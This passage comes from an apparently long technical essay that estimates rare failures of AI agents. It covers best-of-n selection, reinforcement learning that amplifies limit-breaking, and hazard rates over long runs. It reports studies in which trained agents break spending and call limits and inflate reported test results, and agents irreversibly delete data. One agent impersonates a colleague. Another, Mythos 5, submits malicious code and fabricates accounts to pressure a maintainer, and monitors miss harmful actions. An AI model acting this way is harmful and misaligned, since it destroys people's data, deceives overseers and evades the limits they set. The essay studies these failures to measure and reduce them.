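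Gui and colleagues show that, as n grows, quality can change direction as many times as it does along the ranking of scores, so a second flaw higher in the ranking can cause another fall later. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that quality can change direction at most once, which would make the best n easy to find, therefore doesn't hold for every scorer. In some of Gui and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed errors, quality was still rising at 512 drafts, although in theory it must eventually fall. They advise against assuming that a rising curve continues beyond the largest n tested.

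Another option is soft best-of-n, which chooses a draft at random but favors high scores by applying a softmax to them, as a model does to its logits. If deleting the backup scores 1, every other command scores 0, and the softmax multiplies scores by 2, a single deletion among 100 drafts is chosen 7% of the time instead of always. The failure rate then rises to about 7 in 10,000 instead of 100 in 10,000. An unusually good draft is also chosen less often, so soft selection makes most sense when the scorer is unreliable. Aminian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theory and experiments. In Gui and colleagues' six problem cases, a version of soft selection gained about as much as capping n.

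None of these tests can detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 drafts. For a failure that rare, the evaluator can write some failing commands by hand and compare their scores with those of ordinary drafts. If the handwritten commands score above the 95th percentile of ordinary drafts, selection may be making the failure more common.

### Reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so every new task starts from the original failure rate. Other methods carry the results of selection over to later tasks. For example, a developer can revise a prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that score best. Wahi describes a production system in which one such revision raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

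Reinforcement learning writes the result of selection into the weights. In each training round, the samples come from the model that the previous round adjusted, so the changes build up.

Suppose the developer rewards the coding agent for freeing disk space, and each update raises the log-odds of deleting the backup by 0.1. The log-odds start at −9.21, so after about 92 updates the agent deletes the backup half the time. The fine-tuned model starts at −8.52, so it reaches that rate only 7 updates sooner.

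This calculation is too simple, because the training program can't reward a deletion that the agent never samples. Suppose instead that each update uses 1,000 decisions, and that every deletion among them raises the log-odds by 0.1, up to 0.5 per update. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one update in ten includes a deletion, so the rate rises slowly at first. As deletions become more common, the training program rewards them more often, and the rate rises faster.

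| Deletion rate reaches | Updates needed, starting at 1 in 10,000 | Updates needed, starting at 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 41 |
| 1% | 101 | 51 |
| 50% | 111 | 60 |
| 99% | 120 | 69 |

The fine-tune now saves about 50 updates instead of 7, because it makes the agent sample its first deletions twice as often. These are averages, and a run could easily be 20 updates faster or slower by chance. The table also shows that testing may give little warning. After 90 updates, the agent still deletes the backup in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions, and a test of 200 rollouts would have an 83% chance of finding no deletions. By update 120, the agent deletes the backup almost every time.

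In a shorter training run, the failure might never appear. If the agent faces the decision only 5,000 times, its chance of never deleting the backup is 61% at a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 and 37% at 2 in 10,000. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) discusses this dependence on the starting rate as a question of coverage, and isolates the effect by fine-tuning base models to give a chosen quotation different starting probabilities before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the advantage of an early lead "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

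A failure can also become more common during training without being sampled. If training rewards the agent for deleting other large files, it may become more willing to delete the backup too. A developer therefore can't rule out a problem by checking that the agent never deleted the backup during training.

### Violations that grew during training

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where the instructions set a limit but breaking it earned more reward. The model could always complete the task without breaking the limit. In one task, it completed jobs by calling an outside service, and it could complete more of them by making more calls than the instructions allowed.

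| Task | Attempts with a violation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and reporting test results | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Allocating resources within a spending limit | 24 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| Calling an outside service within a limit (nine cases with no violations before training) | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

If the original violation rate in the repair task was 1 in 48, its log-odds rose by at least roughly 6.6, which is more than nine doublings of the odds. But that rate comes from a single violation in 48 attempts and is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 9. Zero violations in 36 attempts is also compatible with a rate of up to 8%, so the violations in the last row may have occurred before training but too rarely to show up.

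An ordinary performance test might not have revealed the problem. In the service task, the trained agent did more real work, partly by breaking the limit. In the repair task, its reported score approached the maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

Rewarding violations in a smaller share of training tasks seems to slow the rise in violations without preventing it. A violation is profitable if it earns more than any run that respects the limit could. With the same amount of training, the agent committed profitable violations in 19% of attempts at the service task when a quarter of the training tasks rewarded them, and in 81% when all of them did. But when Shen continued training with the one-quarter mix to 128 updates, the rate reached 98%.

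Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each run with a violation worked well when applied from the start of training. In the service task, the original model broke the limit in 27% of attempts, the model trained without the penalty in 75%, and the model trained with it in 8%. The penalized model also did more work than the original when it had permission to make more calls. The penalty was much less effective once the model had learned to break the limit. After further training with the penalty, the model still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 after further training without it. This may be partly because training can reward compliant behavior only after the model samples it.

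The penalty works only if the judge detects the violation and the penalty outweighs the extra reward from it. If the judge detects only one deleted backup in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the extra reward.

Shen designed these tasks to reward violations and tested only one small model. The violations were also much more common than the backup failure. The 128-update run used 2,048 rollouts, about 500 of them on tasks that rewarded violations. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts would have had a 95% chance of never appearing in those 500, so the experiments provide little evidence about how quickly training amplifies such rare failures.

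*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for predicting which behaviors training will amplify. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

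*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. In the backup example, a general habit of doing whatever scores best could earn reward on every task, while a habit of deleting backups earns it only when the disk is full. The general habit could therefore grow much faster from the same starting rate and lead the model to delete backups as a side effect.

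Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model favor its grader more. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with their grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change.

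## Rare actions in long runs and agent loops

Even without an attacker, a faulty scorer or further training, a long-running agent can face the same dangerous decision many times. If the coding agent has to decide what to delete 200 times during one large project, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful deletion per decision becomes about 1 in 50 per run. The arithmetic is the same as for a user who retries a request, except that each decision depends on what the agent has already written and done, so the risk can rise or fall during the run.

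### Hazard and the chance of a failure per run

The hazard is the probability that the agent fails at its next opportunity, given that it hasn't failed so far in the run. If h₁ is the hazard at the first opportunity, h₂ the hazard at the second, and so on, the chance of at least one failure in n opportunities is

1 − (1 − h₁)·(1 − h₂)· … ·(1 − hₙ)

When the hazard is the same at every opportunity, this becomes 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With 200 opportunities, the coding agent deletes the backup in 1.98% of runs before the fine-tune and 3.92% after it. A company that tolerates a 1% chance of deletion per run could allow the original agent 100 opportunities and the fine-tuned one 50.

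The first formula holds even if the decisions depend on one another, because each hazard already accounts for the run's history. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that if the hazard is at least ε after every safe history, a run with n opportunities fails with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the same argument, if the hazard never exceeds ε, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

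They also prove that a failure is eventually certain if the lower bounds on the hazard add up to infinity. A hazard that stays above zero can still shrink too fast to meet this condition. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and then falls to 1 in 40,000, 1 in 90,000 and so on, with the square of the number of opportunities, more than 99.98% of runs never include a deletion, however long they last. Even when a failure is eventually certain, it can take extremely long to happen. If the hazard instead falls to 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 and so on, the sum is infinite, but the number of opportunities needed for an even chance of a deletion has about 3,000 digits. For a real agent, the probability of failure within its actual run length is therefore more useful than knowing whether failure is eventually certain.

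### Counting opportunities instead of turns

Shen and colleagues define the hazard per safety-critical opportunity, a point at which the agent could do something forbidden. Most turns of a long run offer no such opportunity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions in the 22-minute run, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

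If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, this run would have about a 1% chance of failing. If only the two outside changes carried that risk, the chance would be 0.02%. Counting every action would make the run look more dangerous after another hour of waiting, even though the agent had done nothing else.

Counting only outside changes can instead undercount opportunities, because an opportunity exists even when the agent makes the safe choice. Each time the coding agent decides what to delete, it could delete the backup, even if it then deletes nothing.

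The number of opportunities also depends on how the agent behaves. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. Suppose a fine-tune leaves the hazard at 1 in 10,000 but makes half of the agent's cleanup commands fail, so it has to decide again. A run then has about 400 opportunities instead of 200, and the chance of a deletion rises to 3.92%, the same as if the fine-tune had doubled the hazard.

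### How the history of a run changes the hazard

A long conversation can raise the hazard even if nothing goes wrong in it. Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios in which a user gives the agent a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, and later assigns a task to which the rule still applies. They varied the length of the harmless conversation in between and whether the user restated the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the conversation was short or the user restated the rule. The rate was 12.4% when the conversation was long and the user didn't restate the rule, a rise of about 2.6 in log-odds. That is almost four times the effect of the backup fine-tune, with no change to the model's weights.

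They then added software that puts the relevant rule back into the prompt and checks each action before the agent carries it out. GPT-5.5 broke no rules in five repetitions of each of the 103 scenarios. If repetitions of the same scenario usually give the same result, this is closer to 103 independent trials than to 515, and the upper bound on the violation rate is about 2.9%.

Mistakes in the history matter too. The usual simple model assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that the number of steps a model can then complete with probability s is about

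ln(s)/ln(p)

A model has an even chance of completing a 69-step task at 99% accuracy per step, or a 693-step task at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

In one test of the assumption that accuracy stays constant, models received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy fell over later turns.

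The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Every model, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of errors increased. The history stayed the same length, so length alone can't explain the drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

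Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the answer right rather than to continue a pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt. Agents that reason before each action may therefore be less prone to the effect.

Mistakes cluster in real agent runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the steps of software-engineering and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

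These differences partly reflect task difficulty, not just the effect of one mistake on the next step, because a hard task makes both steps more likely to be wrong. The running-total experiment isolates the effect of earlier mistakes, but on a toy task. Neither study measured whether ordinary mistakes make an agent more likely to do something dangerous, such as deleting a backup.

### More work or harder work

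Longer runs can fail more often even if the hazard is constant, because they have more opportunities to fail. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether those extra opportunities explain the higher failure rate. The evaluator divides a long task into stages and starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already complete. The evaluator then multiplies the stages' success rates to predict the success rate for the whole task, and compares this prediction with the success rate in full runs.

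Their example is an agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, working through the whole task has made the repairs harder. They call the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success rates, here ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41 nats, the horizon residual.

The comparison is fair only if the stages match those of the full run, since the later stages may otherwise simply be harder. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test with 100 chains of software bugs, as a good example of matching. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when they started from correct code.

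A residual may arise because the agent's earlier changes damaged the code or because the long transcript distracted the model. To find out which, Peng and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing the transcript at intervals while leaving the files as they are.

For rare failures, it is better to compare failure rates directly than to use the residual. If tests of single decisions give a hazard of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would expect 98% of runs with 200 opportunities to be safe. Suppose only 94% are. The residual is just 0.04 nats because both percentages are close to 100%, but the agent deletes the backup in 6% of runs, three times the expected 2%.

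### Failures that cluster in a few runs

When one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. With the software-engineering figures above, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong, and the average run has 28 steps. If mistakes were independent, 25% of runs of that length would have no mistakes, and the rest would average 1.8. With the measured dependence, 43% would have none, and the rest would average 2.3.

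Failures also cluster when some runs are riskier from the start, just as repeated attempts succeed mostly on a few risky prompts. Suppose the coding agent's hazard is 1% in the 1% of runs where the server has no old logs, and zero in all other runs. Then 0.87% of runs with 200 opportunities include a deletion, compared with 1.98% if every run had the same average hazard of 0.01%.

The average hazard in this example falls from 1 in 10,000 at the first opportunity to about 1 in 73,000 at the 200th, even though the hazard never changes within any run. The average falls because risky runs drop out of it when the agent deletes their backups, leaving the safe ones. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more careful as it works.

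### Recovery and irreversible actions

Many mistakes do no lasting damage because the agent corrects them. Rahman and colleagues count a recovery whenever a run contains a mistake but still solves the task. By this measure, agents recovered in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Software agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages often exposed it. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but had less feedback to help them fix it.

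Suppose the coding agent deletes a file it should have kept in 1 of 100 decisions, and restores it nine times out of ten. Over 200 decisions, 87% of runs include at least one such deletion, but only 18% end with a file missing. But if the agent deletes the only backup, it can't restore it. The chance of losing the backup stays at 1.98%, no matter how good the agent is at noticing its mistakes.

Agents can also fail to use evidence that would have helped them recover. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the mistake would have been enough for recovery in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the mistake was part of a plan or policy that the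 agent would have followed again. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

Judging a run only by whether it solved the task can hide irreversible harm. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and clearing it destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

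Their audit of all 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Many came late in a long run, when the agent was trying to free up resources to keep going.

If each unsafe action came from a different run, about 2.6% of runs included one. This is worrying because the runs were ordinary benchmark tasks, not tests designed to provoke harm. The number is uncertain because the two models that served as judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else. It is also a rate per run. Estimating the hazard, or the chance of a destructive action per opportunity, would require counting all the times an agent could have taken one.

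### When outputs become inputs

Whatever an agent writes becomes part of the input for its next step, so a small shift in its token probabilities can grow or shrink over a run. Suppose a stray remark in the coding agent's notes raises the log-odds of deleting large files by 0.1. If the shift at each step is 80% of the shift at the previous step, only 0.01 is left after ten steps. If it is 120%, the shift grows to 0.62, which nearly doubles the odds of deletion.

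Unlike a stray remark, a fine-tune pushes the model in the same direction at every step. If it adds a shift of 0.1 at each step and 80% of the total carries over to the next, the total levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. An evaluator who tested single steps with clean histories would measure a shift of only 0.1.

A lean can't grow forever, and a conversation may instead settle into a stable pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such patterns in 20-turn debates between two language models on 20 controversial topics. One model argued for a position and the other against it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and tracked how the results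 changed over the debate.

When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations began in roughly the same place but moved toward a different region for each model. The same happened when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. In a few settings, they repeated the debates with three random seeds, and the conversations ended in similar regions each time. So early random differences seem to have mostly faded, while differences between the models grew.

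Ko and Geiping use a statistic to show that the regions are separate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses, and treat any value above 1 as separation. But that average includes the spread of both sets of responses, so the value is always above 1. Two sets that overlap completely and have equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored between 1.5 and 1.84, and only Gemini Flash, at 4.08, scored far above 2. The plotted conversations and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

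When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed relatively little but shifted its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Testing a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves with other models.

Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of these drifted from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used, but the cause is still uncertain. All of this evidence concerns style and opinion. It suggests that a slight lean toward risky actions could also grow over a long run, but doesn't show that it does.

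### Safe in all five attempts

Some benchmarks repeat each task to see whether an agent is consistently safe. A common measure, often called Fail@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs fails. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the complement, the share of tasks on which all five runs are safe. Its 110 tasks are ordinary office requests with a hidden risk. In one, an agent must schedule a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing the resignation in a shared calendar.

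| Model | Safe in all five attempts | Safe in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.8% |

Gemini was safe in all five attempts on more tasks than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was safe at least once on more tasks. Together, these results only narrow the failure rate per attempt to between 58% and 72% for Gemini and between 57% and 82% for DeepSeek, so either model could have the lower rate. Publishing the number of failures on each task would show which one does.

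Li and colleagues selected tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so these rates are not estimates for everyday office work. They also average over very different kinds of task. When the request itself didn't conflict with a safety rule, Astra was safe in all five attempts on 27 of 28 file-operation tasks, but on only 65.6% of communication tasks.

Five attempts are far too few for a failure as rare as the backup deletion. This kind of test is more useful for failures that occur in at least a few percent of attempts.

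The runs also have to be long enough. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations that averaged 14.7 turns, some with simulated attackers who adapted to the model's replies. The rate of unsafe completions ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Some failures came only after several safe steps, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed them.

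### Replaying the UK AISI incident

After a serious failure, an evaluator can restart the agent from just before the harmful action to see how likely that action was and what might have prevented it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after a July 2026 test of hacking skills, run with internet access on and some safety filters off. During the test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

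Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Across both challenges, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

The replays used compaction, in which software replaces the transcript of a long run with a summary so that the agent can continue. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarized the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, while another program with no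 internet access made up realistic responses to its commands. In separate trials, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval about 3% to 31%).

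Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often. Asking a model which actions would be wrong is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does during a task.

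These rates apply only once a run has reached the point of attack, as with the resampling of reasoning text described earlier. If an agent reaches that point in 1 of 1,000 runs and then always attacks, its failure rate per run is 1 in 1,000. But the result is strong evidence that steps are not independent, because an agent already carrying out a harmful plan can be far more likely to take the next harmful step than its average rate over all runs. The summary still described the earlier plan, which may have encouraged the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that a real instruction not to attack would often be in the system or user prompt, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

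### What to log

To estimate a hazard from an agent's runs, the evaluator needs a record of safe decisions as well as failures. For the backup agent, the log might include the following.

| Item | What to log for the backup agent |
|---|---|
| Opportunities | Every decision about what to delete, including the safe ones, with its position in the run |
| First failure | The opportunity at which the agent first tries to delete the backup, or the total number of opportunities if it never does |
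| Severity | What the agent deleted or tried to delete, and what the loss would cost |
| Reversibility | Whether another copy existed, and whether anyone restored it |
| History | Earlier mistakes, the length of the transcript, any compaction, and whether the safety rules were still in the prompt |

The log should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor can miss harmful behavior when the model's reasoning makes it sound acceptable. Searching for suspicious keywords isn't enough either, since it missed 77% of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit.

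The hazard at a given position is the number of runs that first fail there, divided by the number that reach it without failing. Suppose 10,000 runs each have at least 100 opportunities to delete the backup, and the agent deletes it in 100 of those runs within the first 100 opportunities. The hazard is then about 1 in 10,000 per opportunity. Only 4,000 runs continue for another 100 opportunities, and the agent deletes the backup in 120 of them, so the hazard rises to about 3 in 10,000. An evaluator who pooled all the opportunities would get 1.6 in 10,000 and predict a deletion in 3.1% of runs with 200 opportunities. Using the two hazards separately gives 3.9%, because the pooled figure gives too much weight to the safer early decisions.

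## Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A widely used model answers millions of prompts a day, but its developer may have tested only a few thousand before release. From those tests, the developer has to forecast how many failures will occur in deployment and how risky the worst prompt will be.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

The expected number of failures is the number of responses multiplied by the average failure rate. The table gives the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure for the backup agent, before and after the fine-tune. Here, each response is one decision about what to delete.

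| Responses | Expected failures, before and after | Chance of at least one, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 9.5% and 18% |
| 10,000 | 1 and 2 | 63% and 86% |
| 100,000 | 10 and 20 | above 99.99% for both |
| 1,000,000 | 100 and 200 | effectively 100% for both |

Beyond about 100,000 responses, the chance of at least one failure no longer distinguishes the two versions, so the expected number of failures is the better forecast. The two quantities are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat them as equal for a model that gets a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. The expected number is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%.

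If failures are independent and 100 are expected, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120. The uncertainty in the measured failure rate is often much larger than this variation. An evaluator who saw ten deletions in 100,000 test runs should forecast a range of about 50 to 180 per million runs.

An average also doesn't show which users will have the failures. If the agent deletes the backup half the time on one prompt, a company that runs this prompt every night will probably lose its backup within days. An attacker who finds the prompt can also pass it on. A test set of 1,000 prompts probably won't include this prompt, but a million real prompts might.

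### Extending a line from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast the failure rate of the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test set. Their method has six steps:

1. Measure the failure rate p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each rate into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. Assume that a share i/(m+1) of all prompts would score at least as high as the i-th highest.
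4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.)
6. Convert the score back into a failure rate, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A failure rate of 1 in a million has a score of −2.6, a rate of 1% has a score of −1.5, and a rate of 50% has a score of 0.37. Scores can rise without limit while rates stay below 100%, so extending the line never gives a forecast above 100%.

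Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share of values above a threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

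Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for why prompts should belong to this family. Picking the worst of n prompts is a crude form of optimization. When developers optimize a model in training, its average loss (the negative log-probability it gives to the right text) tends to fall as a power of the effort. By analogy, −ln p for the riskiest prompt should shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

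### A worked forecast

Suppose an evaluator measures the backup agent's failure rate in 999 different situations. Four of the ten highest rates are as follows.

| Rank | Share of situations at least this risky | Failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99% | −1.53 |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 0.60% | −1.63 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 | 0.28% | −1.77 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.15% | −1.87 |

I chose these numbers to lie on a straight line, with a = −6.67 and b = −17.1.

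Along this line, the score rises by 0.345 each time the share falls tenfold, which gives these forecasts:

| Situations in the deployment | Score of the riskiest | Its failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −1.18 | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | −0.84 | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.49 | 19% |

If the line describes the whole population of situations, the average failure rate is still only about 1 in 10,000, but nearly a quarter of all failures come from the riskiest 0.1% of situations. The test set contains about one situation from that group.

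Jones and colleagues use the line to make three kinds of forecast. The worst-query risk is the failure rate of the riskiest prompt, which in the example is 19% for a million situations. The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds some threshold. In the example, about 1 situation in 100,000 has a rate above 10%, and about 1 in 300 million has a rate above 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. Jones and colleagues calculate it by drawing a failure rate at random for each prompt, using the measured rates for ordinary prompts and the line for the rarest ones. For 10,000 situations, the aggregate risk would be about 60%.

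A small shift can matter a lot for the riskiest prompt. If the fine-tune raises the log-odds of deletion by 0.69 in every situation, the failure rate on the riskiest of a million prompts rises from 19% to 33%. An evaluator who repeated the 999 measurements after the fine-tune and fitted a new line would forecast about 30%, close to the true 33%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability of one exact harmful sentence across 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

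The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, so typical queries determined its forecasts for extreme ones. It was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten result, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. With test sets of 1,000 queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with about 2 for most deployment sizes with 100 queries.

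Forecasts were much closer when the behavior was more common. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those with a key ingredient or technique. The typical forecast of the worst query's rate was off by a factor of about 1.5, while using the highest rate in the test set was off by a factor of about 3. When no test query had a failure rate above 50% but a deployment query did, the method forecast this 75% of the time.

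Another test covered ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, answering these questions is very different from running commands as an agent.

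Angell and colleagues extended this kind of forecast to outputs scored by a judge, using their importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 rewritten harmful requests. They took 30% of the requests and measured what share had a failure rate above some threshold. They then put that share into the formula for repeated attempts, which predicted well how likely a sample from the other 70% was to include at least one such request. But this was an easy test, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split probably put rewrites of the same request in both.

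A forecast needs many prompts, because one rewrite of a prompt raised Phi-4's rate of harmful answers from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

### Kinds of prompt that the test set lacks

The forecast can fail badly if the test set doesn't include the riskiest kinds of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on user prompts labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

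They trace the error to three sources. One is chance, which affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 999 prompts as a 1-in-1,000 prompt, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with rarity. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

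Another source of error is curvature. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than a straight line toward the extreme, and too high if they climb more slowly. The last source is a kind of prompt missing from the test set, which always lowers the forecast. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 situations the agent finds the backup in a folder named "old", and that it deletes the backup half the time in those situations. A test set of 999 situations has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The evaluator would then still forecast a worst failure rate of 19% for a million situations, even though about 100 of them have a rate of 50%.

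Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run that had no safeguard and used the same split throughout, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that chance fell. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

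### Replaying real conversations

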